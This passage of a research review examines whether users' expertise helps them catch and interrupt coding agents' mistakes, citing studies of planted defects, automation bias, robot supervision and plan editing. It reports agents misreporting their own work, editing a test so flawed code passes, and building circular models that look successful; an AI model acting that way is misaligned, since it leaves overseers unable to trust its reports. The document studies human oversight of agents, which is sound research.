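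The "nitpicker" label is not evidence that experts push back more, because nobody measured what the users knew. Comparing how often nitpickers and vague requesters correct the agent would also be circular, since the definition of a nitpicker includes making detailed corrections and the definition of a vague requester excludes it. The classifying model is also instructed to choose "vague requester" when a user mostly sends short commands or confirmations, so a senior engineer who writes one excellent specification and then only replies "yes" could easily get that label.

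The labels are also fairly unreliable. The model matched the agreed human label in 69% of test cases, and two human annotators independently agreed on 71 of 90 sessions. Individual users also vary between sessions. On average, about a quarter of a user's sessions don't have that user's usual label, as we would expect if the label reflects the task and the agent's performance as well as the person.

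How often users push back varies with the task. They pushed back after 74% of prompts in a cluster about the visual interface of web pages and apps, compared with about 46% overall. A likely reason is that anyone can see a button in the wrong place, while noticing that a refund has gone to the wrong ledger takes some knowledge of accounting. If so, a high pushback rate can reflect easily visible mistakes as much as users' knowledge.

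### Corrections that leave no record

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined pushback more closely in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used a language model to extract episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted. A second pass discarded almost half of these because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. In one common error, the model had flagged behavior as a problem although the developer had never objected to it. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine.

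These records are good evidence of what developers complain about. The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38% of episodes, misread the developer's intent in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, and some episodes fall into more than one category. The records are not independent of the SWE-chat figures, because 5,785 of the sessions come from an earlier release of that collection. Tang and colleagues compare editors with command-line tools, and earlier sessions with later ones, but they don't compare developers who know more with developers who know less.

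More importantly, an episode counts only if the developer objected in the chat, which leaves out cases where the developer silently rejects the agent's change or fixes the file by hand. This probably hides more of experts' corrections than novices', because a novice often can't fix the code and has to tell the agent that something is wrong.

Observation of professionals suggests that such silent fixes are common. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers with 3 to 25 years' experience use agents on tasks of their own choosing, for 45 minutes each. The nine who were working within their field all carefully reviewed every change the agent made. When a change needed revising, five of them told the agent to revise it and four edited the code themselves, one of them to avoid having to explain everything again later.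 A log of chat messages would not show the corrections made by those four, although they supervised the agent as closely as the other five.

The four remaining developers were working on unfamiliar tasks. One wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly to explain the existing system. The other three let the agent write the code and did not necessarily read it, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's output. Two of them refused to let the agent install additional software packages, and the third used a debugger to trace faulty behavior in the agent's code.

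So these developers kept overriding the agent outside their own field, but they relied on what they could still judge, such as whether the program ran and whether a new package was necessary. They would catch a crash or an unwanted installation this way, but would be much less likely to catch the edited test in the free-shipping example, where the program runs and the tests pass.

The comparison covers very few people, and in one passage Huang and colleagues list one of the nine as working outside that person's field. Even the developers on unfamiliar tasks had years of general engineering experience, so the observations cannot show what someone without it would do.

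The professionals were most alike in the control they exercised before the agent started. All 11 who were building something new shaped the design themselves, by writing the plan, by revising the agent's draft or by having the agent polish their own. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Developers assigned a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. A step here is an instruction, whereas the 12 actions per prompt in Anthropic's expert sessions are things the agent did to carry out instructions, so the two figures don't conflict. Adding one field to a data type is a single step, though the agent may need to read several files, edit two and run the tests.

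Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers, who reported having to modify the agent's code about half the time on average. Of these, 65 described their own expertise as critical to using agents well. Huang and colleagues recruited the developers through AI-related projects on GitHub and expected them to be enthusiasts, which makes the amount of rework more surprising.

### Why experienced developers accept more code

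Suproteem Sarkar's study of Cursor found that more experienced developers accept more of the agent's code, although we might expect experts to reject more if they scrutinize agents closely. The study draws on 1,000 organizations and more than 86,000 developers, and Research-Driven Engineering Leadership summarizes it in *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* An additional 6.6 years of work experience (one standard deviation) was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code, even after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. Years of work are only a rough guide to task expertise, but unlike Anthropic's ratings, they don't depend on how the session went.

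Experienced developers might accept more changes because their instructions produce better code, because they are better at recognizing good code, or because they check less. Suppose a developer receives 100 changes, of which 30 are faulty, and accepts 75, made up of 63 sound changes and 12 faulty ones. Any of the three explanations could produce a 6% increase, to about 80. If clearer instructions reduced the faulty changes to 20, a developer who checked as before would accept 72 sound changes and 8 faulty ones. A developer with better judgment might accept 69 sound and 11 faulty, and one who checks less might accept 65 sound and 15 faulty. All three accept 80 changes, but the one who checks less accepts nearly twice as many faulty ones as the one who gives clearer instructions.

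There is some evidence that more experienced developers have higher acceptance rates because they give better instructions. They were more likely to send planning messages before any code was written, and people who planned first had higher acceptance rates. But the difference in planning was only 1.6 percentage points per 6.6 years of experience. Unless one plan improves many later changes, that is too small to explain much of the higher acceptance, and the rest would have to come from clearer wording, better-chosen tasks or something other than instructions.

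Sarkar's results on autocomplete, an older kind of tool that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, are evidence against the idea that experienced developers accept more agent changes simply because they are careless. If experience made people lax in general, experienced developers should have accepted more autocomplete suggestions too, but less experienced developers accepted more of them. However, a programmer can check a line of autocomplete at a glance, while an agent's change may run to hundreds of lines across a dozen files, so a busy senior developer could check autocomplete carefully and still skim the agent's changes.

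Designers accepted agent-written code 14% more often than engineers did. Most designers presumably know less about code than engineers, so people with less technical knowledge can evidently have high acceptance rates too. The designers may have asked for simpler things, or judged the result by how it looked on screen.

Baumann and colleagues give another reason not to treat acceptance as a measure of quality. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65% of the agent's lines survived into the final version, compared with 56% where people and agents shared the writing. Yet the agent-written commits introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line as the shared ones. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate could mean that the agent's output was better targeted or that people scrutinized it less, and the security figures make it hard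 to rule out less scrutiny.

After the agent became the default in Cursor, organizations merged 39% more code changes, and the rate at which they reversed changes did not rise significantly over six months. This is weak evidence against carelessness, because the study compares only 24 organizations with 8 and doesn't separate experienced developers from the rest. People also reverse only the mistakes they notice. Better instructions and better judgment together seem a likelier explanation than neglect, but Sarkar's figures don't show how much each contributes.

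### Interrupting less, or needing to less

None of these studies measured how often people with more task expertise interrupt an agent, so there is no direct evidence that experts interrupt more or less than others. There is better evidence that experts prevent some of the need to interrupt. They plan before the agent starts, get into trouble less often and accept more of what it produces. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so when an instruction leaves a gap, the agent usually guesses. Experts may prevent some of this guessing because they are more likely to know which gaps matter and to fill them in the prompt.

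The episodes collected by Tang and colleagues show roughly how much better instructions could help. Tang and colleagues attribute 44% of misread intentions, or about 12% of all episodes, to an instruction that left out something important, which a better prompt might have prevented. But they attribute 74% of broken constraints, or about 28% of all episodes, to the agent's failure to follow an instruction that the developer had already given. The cause labels matched those of human experts only 72% of the time, and underspecified instructions may have contributed to other kinds of failure too. Still, good instructions seem unlikely to prevent a large share of the failures, and even an expert has to notice those and step in.

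Whether experts interrupt more or less often than novices may also depend on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. If both groups interrupted 5% of turns, a novice whose turns last five actions would stop the agent once in every 100 actions, and an expert whose turns last 12 actions would stop it once in every 240. The expert would have to interrupt 12% of turns to match the novice's rate per action, so experts could interrupt a larger share of turns than novices and still stop the agent less often per action. A study could compare the two measures by using Anthropic's existing logs to rate expertise from the opening prompt and count interruptions both per turn and per action.

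## Whether novices miss an agent's mistakes

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted mistakes in a coding agent's work and counted the ones people missed. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. Beginners fixed about one in six of the silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed more than half. But these results come from very few cases, and other experiments give conflicting results on how much skill helps.

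### Planting defects in an agent's code

The participants were 19 to 35 years old and reported at least basic Python skills. Six called themselves beginners, able to read and write simple scripts, while 23 chose "intermediate" and 7 "advanced". For each task, a participant read a list of requirements and asked the agent to write one function, which the agent inserted into the file. The participant could then read or edit the code, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent. The code had to pass hidden automated checks before the participant could move on. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

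Each participant worked on six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two and contained a silent defect that the checks missed in another two. In the other two, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. After the first three tasks, the experimenters showed participants how their solutions had performed.

One task was to calculate each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds, as it did cancellations, instead of subtracting them. If a member paid $40 and got $40 back, the code gave a total of $40 instead of zero. Rerunning the example in the instructions or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the defect. To find it, a participant had to test a refund or read the line of code that handled refunds. Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect fixed it.

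Other defects were much harder to find. In a timetable task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Only one participant in 12 fixed the error.

### Results by Python skill

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects resolved | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
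| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% | 2 of 12 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% | 18 of 46 |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% | 8 of 14 |

Dissanayake and colleagues give only percentages for each group. The counts here are based on an assumed two silent defects per person. They add up to the 28 defects participants resolved in total, although one of the 72 tasks has no recorded outcome.

The correlation between skill and success was modest (ρ = 0.34). If skill made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would still occur in about one in 24 such experiments (p = 0.041). The groups were so small that two more successes would have raised the beginners' success rate to 33%, close to the intermediate group's 39%. Participants also faced different defects, some far harder than others, and a plain correlation doesn't adjust for who got which. The six beginners could easily have been given more than their share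 of the timetable task.

The experiment also scored repairs, which are harder than noticing a defect. In four cases, participants recognized the defect but failed to fix it. Someone supervising an agent only needs to recognize a mistake to stop it, and beginners are the most likely to see a fault they can't repair. If all four cases involved beginners, they recognized at most 6 of their 12 defects. The gap in noticing may therefore be narrower than the gap in the table.

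Participants who often delegated multistep tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at resolving defects than those who rarely did (p > 0.48). With 36 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result does not support the idea that heavy users of Claude Code interrupt more because they have become better at spotting mistakes.

### Where the checking broke down

Most people who missed a defect had done some checking of their own. Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each person got. The 43 unresolved defects break down as follows.

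| How far the participant got | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

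In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never tested any particular requirement. But participants recognized the defect 30 of the 35 times they produced evidence that exposed it. Their main difficulty was thinking of the right test. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper- and lower-case letters, tried a mix, and found the fault. Another understood what the code should output but not how all of it worked, and accepted the code once the tests passed.

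Knowing the task should help most at this point, because someone who has handled refunds before is more likely to try a refund. This is an inference, since the published breakdown doesn't separate beginners from advanced programmers.

People also improved quickly once they learned that the checks could hide faults. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. This gain is about as large as the gap between beginners and intermediates. Participants did some checking of their own in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but they recognized the defect in 31% of cases in the first and 54% in the second. Practice with the interface may have contributed, but warning people and showing them their own failures seems to partly make up for a lack of skill.

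The effect of a warning may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is only suggestive. If the effect does fade, the experiment may make people look more vigilant than they are at work, because four of its six tasks contained a defect and a developer whose agent has been right all morning gets far fewer reminders.

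### Equal results, unequal understanding

With an agent, novices can produce work as good as an expert's but understand it less. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant on a 5×5 board. They compared an agent that edited the students' files with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so that students using the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students first took a quiz on web programming, so the measure of expertise did not depend on how the session went.

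Students who did better on the quiz built more accurate games with the chatbot, but quiz scores did not predict accuracy with the agent, because nearly everyone who used it built an accurate game. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained, what a particular piece did, and how the game would change if that piece were different. Among agent users, those whose quiz scores showed less knowledge of web programming understood less of the code they had submitted.

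The experiment contained no planted mistakes, so it measured comprehension, which people need to catch mistakes, rather than how well they catch them. Someone who knows web programming will also answer questions about almost any web page better, so the quiz and the comprehension questions partly measure the same knowledge. But the result does suggest that a novice's weakness is easy to overlook because the finished work shows no sign of it as long as the agent gets things right.

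Students who reviewed the agent's changes carefully tended to understand more. Seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for six who accepted them by sending the next prompt. But the careful reviewers had also scored higher on the first quiz (71% to 60%), so they may have understood more because they already knew more.

In one radiology experiment, experience made a clear difference only when the machine was wrong. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, readers at all levels of experience classified about 80% of mammograms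 correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced readers, 25% among moderately experienced readers and 45% among very experienced readers. The comparison with agents is loose because a radiologist can't test a mammogram the way a programmer can test a function.

Later medical studies suggest that inexperienced readers defer to AI whichever way it errs. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Wrong estimates cut early-stage residents' accuracy in choosing the next step from 77% to 45%, while advanced residents' accuracy barely changed (91% and 89%). The early-stage residents did worse both when the AI understated the risk of a cancer and when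 it overstated the risk of a benign lesion. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI's false alarms also swayed inexperienced readers most. They rated 19 of 30 scans as clearly normal without the AI but only 7 with it, whereas very experienced readers rated 19 as clearly normal both times.

If novices defer to a coding agent in the same way, most of their mistakes will be failures to interrupt it when they should, because an agent that reports that an edit succeeded is in effect advising them that the edit is right.

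### Mistakes that experts miss too

People who know a subject may not use that knowledge. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a technology company spend 30 minutes on a data-science problem with a coding agent. They used a detailed survey of data-science experience to class eight participants as experts and twelve as novices. Participants had to build a model to predict which employees would leave. The data did not record who had left, a fact included in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute for that record.

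In pilot runs, the agent usually made a circular model. For example, it might label employees as likely to leave because they spent little time in meetings, then use time in meetings to "predict" those labels. Such a model has a measured accuracy of 90% or more but gives no information about who will leave. The program still runs, the notebook looks complete, and the high score looks like success.

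Fifteen participants, nine novices and six experts, got as far as building a model. Seven of the novices and four of the experts built a circular model without noticing. The other two experts, both data scientists, noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it. The other two novices avoided it without showing that they knew about it. Expertise may therefore have been necessary here, but it was far from sufficient, and the sample is too small to show how much it helped.

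Some experts did no better than the novices, seemingly because of how they worked with the agent. Four experts questioned the agent's choices closely, including the two who noticed the circularity. Another expert handed the whole job to several subagents, chose not to inspect their work along the way, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Three of the eight experts scored zero on questions about what they had built. One novice had agents criticize each other's work, and another asked the agent whether it had met the requirements. Both finished with complete notebooks, but their models were circular.

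The experts' careful approach was slow. Only two of the eight experts produced a full working analysis with example results, compared with six of the twelve novices, so the novices did better if judged only on whether they finished the job.

The clearest evidence that skill doesn't help people spot mistakes comes from Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge whether assertions written by a language model were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the faulty ones as faulty. Neither programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions nor use of language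 models predicted how often they were right.

One function in the experiment returned the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. A faulty assertion gave the expected result as [1, 1], so it would have rejected the right answer. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognized that it was right.

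Several explanations could reconcile this with the results by Python skill. Most of the 86 programmers had at least moderate Python proficiency, so the experiment had few beginners to compare with the rest. They also judged small, self-contained puzzles, where everyone may have had the necessary knowledge and success depended on patiently working through an example. In the refund task, participants had to decide what to test, so experience could help more. If experienced programmers were more willing to reject assertions, they could have caught more faults but also rejected more sound assertions, and overall accuracy could hide that difference. The effect of skill among the 36 participants may also have been partly luck.

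Novices can also miss mistakes that they know enough to catch. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of an AI's data analyses. None of the participants had professional experience in programming or data science. The researchers warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three who did best. Even so, most of the first ten participants did not object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, though marketers know that holidays affect sales.

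The same participants did somewhat better with an open contradiction. The AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Eight of nine other participants caught the same flaw when they saw a similar analysis as a list of separate steps. The study included no data scientists for comparison, so it can't show how much worse non-programmers are at catching such mistakes. But it suggests that an unfamiliar technical setting can keep people from using what they know, and a clearer account of the agent's steps sometimes helps.

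### Confidence and time

Dissanayake and colleagues found little sign that participants felt unsure when they missed a defect, so doubt may not prompt novices to ask for help. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the timetable task, where 11 of 12 people failed, it was 4.08. Less experienced programmers missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident.

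Participants were better at judging how carefully they had checked than whether they were right. The sixteen who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost one point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. A supervisor might therefore learn more by asking "Did you check this as carefully as usual?" than "Are you sure it's right?"

Confidence was also weakly linked to accuracy in other studies. The programmers in the assertion experiment rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Incomplete explanations of the assertions raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25, but did not make people more accurate. Among the 20 professionals whom Ma and colleagues observed, those who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in the result (ρ = 0.68), but their work was no better.

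A better display does not necessarily help people catch more of an agent's mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed one that listed a web agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. Their 12 participants found errors faster with the new display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been without it. In the same project, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Novices may be especially prone to this because the process is often the only part of the work they can judge, but the researchers did not compare people by skill.

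The time participants spent was a better guide to their success than their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the code, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have led to success on the other tasks. In the assertion experiment, where participants had nothing to repair, they spent 123 seconds on faulty assertions that they caught and 97 seconds on those they wrongly accepted. Closer scrutiny seems to take longer, but the difference is much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

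### Correct code and finished work

The experiment with planted defects also included 72 tasks in which the agent's code was correct. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often beginners rejected or damaged this code. They do report that, allowing for the time spent, participants typed and moved the cursor about as much on correct code as on code with silent defects, but this does not show what participants changed.

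Without those false alarms, we can't tell whether the advanced programmers had higher sensitivity or just a lower criterion. If they had also "corrected" half of the sound solutions, their 57% would be much weaker evidence of sensitivity. Kaufman and colleagues report both rates, but not separately for novices and experts. Their participants caught 49% of faulty assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of sound ones, which gives a sensitivity (d') of only about 0.6.

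The main limitation here is that participants judged finished edits and never had to decide whether to stop an agent during a long job. The results therefore show how well people detect mistakes, but not when they would interrupt. The refund task took about six minutes on average, far longer than a typical Claude Code turn. A person who can find a defect only by devising and running a test will therefore usually find it too late to interrupt, however skilled they are.

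Expertise could matter more during a run if it lets people recognize a bad step at a glance. A programmer who has worked on billing might see the agent put refunds and cancellations in the same branch of the code and stop it at once, whereas a beginner would notice nothing wrong until a customer complained. But the code may go by too fast for either of them to catch the mistake. An experimenter could test this by planting the same defects partway through a longer run, letting people stop the agent at any moment, and counting how many steps the agent takes after a defect before they stop it.

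## Whether novices stop agents that are doing fine

People who miss an agent's mistakes might also stop it when nothing is wrong, but the experiments on silent defects don't report false alarms separately for novices and experts. The most direct evidence is from an experiment that used a simulated exploring robot rather than a language-model agent. Novices intervened earlier than people who knew robotics, and their interventions helped less. Both results are weaker than the published statistics suggest, and stopping early is sometimes the right decision.

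### A robot in four tunnels

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 staff members and doctoral students at two Australian research institutions to supervise a tracked robot in a simulator. The robot had to explore as much of an unknown tunnel as possible before time ran out. Participants saw its planned path, its camera feeds and a 3D map that grew as it moved. They could help by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to.

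The researchers recorded the robot's runs in advance, so everyone saw the same behavior until they intervened. Each of the four runs contained a planned failure. In three, the robot got stuck in a narrow passage, at a dead end or near an obstacle after a steep slope. In the fourth, it went back down a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a new one. The runs also included smaller delays, such as a hesitation at an intersection, after which the robot started moving again by itself.

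Participants could intervene only once per run, and doing so stopped the simulation. The researchers later continued it from that point to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

They timed interventions from the moment when the robot had been stuck at the planned failure for 10 seconds, a reference point based on the scenario designers' judgment. An intervention at minus 40 seconds therefore came 30 seconds before the robot got stuck.

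After the sessions, the researchers grouped participants by self-reported experience. The 11 novices had little or no background in AI, robotics or similar simulations. The 11 intermediates knew something about AI and robotics but had never used this simulator, and the 5 experienced participants had worked extensively with the simulator or in the field.

Novices intervened earlier than the other two groups, who intervened closer to the planned failures. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the others waited because they were familiar with the robot's behavior and gave it time to recover. That can't be the whole explanation, because the intermediates also waited even though this simulator was new to them. Perhaps they waited because they knew that exploring robots in general often hesitate and then continue.

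Jiang and colleagues cite a similar result from *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences* (Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar, 2013), which they say found that novices issued stop commands more often than experts. But those participants were steering the robots themselves, and had to coordinate several of them to handle an object without dropping it. The novices may have stopped often because their driving was going badly, rather than because they lost patience with a machine working on its own.

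### How certain the timing difference is

Jiang and colleagues report that expertise significantly affected timing, F(2, 96) = 5.35, p = 0.006. The F statistic compares the differences between groups with the scatter within them. The 96 is the error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about that scatter. It is the 108 timings (27 people in four tunnels) minus one for each of the 12 group and tunnel averages.

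This calculation treats each person's four timings as though they came from four different people, but someone who is patient in one tunnel will probably be patient in the next. Expertise is a property of the person, so the test should compare 27 people in three groups, which leaves 27 − 3 = 24 degrees of freedom.

With 24 degrees of freedom, the same F gives a p-value of about 0.012. Even that is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that a person's timings in different tunnels are uncorrelated after allowing for expertise. If their correlation is ρ, the corrected F is 5.35 / (1 + 3ρ).

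| Correlation between one person's timings | Corrected F | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.35 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 4.12 | 0.029 |
| 0.2 | 3.34 | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 2.82 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 0.14 |

So the result is no longer significant at the 5% level if the correlation is about 0.2 or higher. People's habits of stepping in are probably at least that consistent. The paper doesn't report the correlation, but anyone with the raw timings could calculate it in a few minutes.

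The correction makes the difference less certain but no smaller. If the analysis used seconds, its sums of squares imply that novices stepped in about 70 seconds before the others on average, while individual timings varied by about 110 seconds around their group's average. That is a large gap if it is real. The experiment is reasonable evidence that novices intervene early, but it needs repeating with more people, especially because only five participants were experienced.

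### What the early interventions achieved

The robot covered more ground after help from intermediate and experienced participants than after help from novices. After novices intervened, the area it covered did not differ significantly from what it covered alone (p = 0.13), and some novices' interventions made it do worse.

The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit or harm from novices' help, so it doesn't show that their help is worthless. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis included only four runs of the robot alone, one per tunnel, against 44 with a novice's help. With so few solo runs, the margin of error for this comparison is nearly twice as wide as for the comparison between novices and experienced participants.

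The other comparisons of area have problems too. Jiang and colleagues report that intermediate and experienced participants outperformed both novices and the solo robot (p < 0.001). But the overall test of differences between the groups gave F = 2.97. With an F that small, no comparison using the same data and error estimate could have a p-value below about 0.004, even before correcting for the number of comparisons.

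Participants could intervene only once per run, which also put early helpers at a disadvantage. Someone who redirected the robot at its first hesitation could not intervene again when it reached the planned failure. Someone supervising a real robot or a coding agent could. Novices also chose worse waypoints. In the run with the narrow passage, novices and intermediates sent the robot into the passage, while experienced participants guided it away. Part of the novices' poor result may therefore come from where they sent the robot rather than when they intervened.

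In the run where the robot went back over ground it had already covered, it did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end of the mission, when it chose the wrong tunnel. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The analysis appears to include an intervention time for every participant in every run, so most people must have used their intervention on something else.

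That run is the experiment's best evidence that people interfere with a robot that is doing fine, but it applies to participants in general, not just novices. All four runs also contained a planned failure, so any participant who expected trouble in every tunnel was right, and the experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate for any group.

Novices were less effective but no less confident. On a 10-point scale, they rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.17 for intermediates. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered, and the eight who didn't were four novices and four intermediates. The published F of 23.29 seems to be wrong, since the reported averages and spreads give about 9. An F of 9 is still unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.002), so the low confidence of the intermediates looks real. They may have known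 enough to see how an intervention could go wrong.

### When stopping early is sensible

Even a false alarm can be a sensible decision, because a supervisor looking at a stalled robot doesn't know whether it will recover, and waiting to find out takes time.

Let *q* be the chance that the robot recovers without help, *S* the cost of stepping in, and *D* the extra loss if the supervisor waits and the robot stays stuck. Stepping in at once costs *S*. Waiting costs *S* + *D*, but only when the robot fails to recover, so it is the better choice on average when

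*q* × *S* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

If stepping in takes 30 seconds of the supervisor's time and waiting for an agent that doesn't recover wastes another 20, the supervisor should wait whenever the agent's chance of recovering is above 40%. If waiting in vain would instead lose 3,000 seconds' worth of work, as it might with a coding agent that seems about to delete a database, the supervisor should wait only if that chance is above 99%.

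A novice has to guess *q*. Someone who has never seen the robot free itself might put the chance at 20% and step in at once, even if the robot actually recovers 80% of the time. Stepping in is reasonable given that estimate, but the estimate is wrong, and an hour of watching the robot might correct it. Telling the novice to be less cautious in general would be worse, because that advice would also apply when the database is at risk.

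The tunnel task favored waiting, because waiting lost only some exploration time, while stepping in used up the participant's one chance to help. Novices who stepped in early there might do well at a job where delays do more harm.

Intervening can also disrupt the work. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) explains that a robot swarm needs time to settle after one instruction before it is ready for the next, a property swarm researchers call *neglect benevolence*. A developer who corrects a coding agent every few seconds may cause similar trouble.

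Researchers can use a recorded run to check whether an early stop helped. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA* with language-model agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. A supervisor watched each run and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as issuing a refund. The researchers then restored the shop to its state at that moment and let the agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. They compared the two success rates so that the supervisor got no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway.

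The supervisors were other language models, so the results are not evidence about human novices, but they do show the effects that early and needless interventions can have. Each of the five supervisors intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 runs that were heading for success. These interventions did almost no harm, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. The main drawback was the interruption itself, which Canale and Soulis treated as equivalent to losing 5 percentage points of success.

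Stepping in too early did more damage in the runs that were heading for failure. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene earliest and helped least, raising the success rate by 31 points, compared with 45 for the best supervisor. Most of its interventions made the agent look something up, and the agent could still make its mistake afterwards. When the same model saw the complete run and knew that the agent had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45 points. As in the tunnels, the supervisor had only one chance to intervene, which makes acting too soon more harmful than usual.

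### Meddling with a correct plan

There is some evidence that ordinary users spoil the work of language-model agents that are doing well. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people recruited online used an agent for everyday tasks such as banking and travel. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Three of the six plans were correct and three were flawed, and about half of the participants could edit the plans before the agent acted on them.

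Users' edits made all three correct plans worse on average. In one task, the agent got the right result 95% of the time when nobody changed the plan or its execution, and 75% when users could edit the plan but not the execution. Editing raised the success rate of one of the flawed plans, but only from zero to about 10%.

The 127 participants who could not edit the plans still said whether they trusted them. Based on the published averages, they distrusted about 13% of both the flawed and the correct plans, so they were roughly no better than chance at telling the two apart (d' near zero). One flawed plan usually produced the right result anyway, so trusting it was not much of a mistake, but excluding it barely changes the comparison.

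These participants accepted flawed plans at the same rate as they doubted sound ones. The published comparisons don't separate people by expertise, so they can't show whether novices are worse at this than other people. Revising a plan also involves less time pressure than stopping an agent halfway through a job.

### Whether experts override correct systems

Experts, rather than novices, may be the ones who interfere too much. In an experiment by Logg and colleagues (2019), 70 American national-security professionals and 301 members of the public made estimates, received advice and could then revise their answers. One question asked for the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016. The advice was 20%, and Tesla fell just short. The professionals moved less toward the advice than the public did, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their final forecasts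 were less accurate than the public's.

The professionals also discounted advice from people, so they seem to have been stubborn in general rather than suspicious of machines. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites this experiment alongside research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Similarly, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions from an AI. People with no tutoring background mostly followed the AI, including when it was wrong, but were more accurate overall.

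But ignoring advice is easier than stopping an agent, because a forecaster keeps her own answer unless she acts to change it, while a developer has to step in to avoid getting the agent's. A stubborn, busy expert might therefore reject a lot of advice but interrupt very few agents. Sarkar also found that more experienced developers accept slightly more of an agent's code, which is evidence against the idea that experts habitually override good work.

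Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a decision closer to stopping an agent. They ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, drafted AI teammates that could buzz in and answer without permission. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. Between questions, a team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game.

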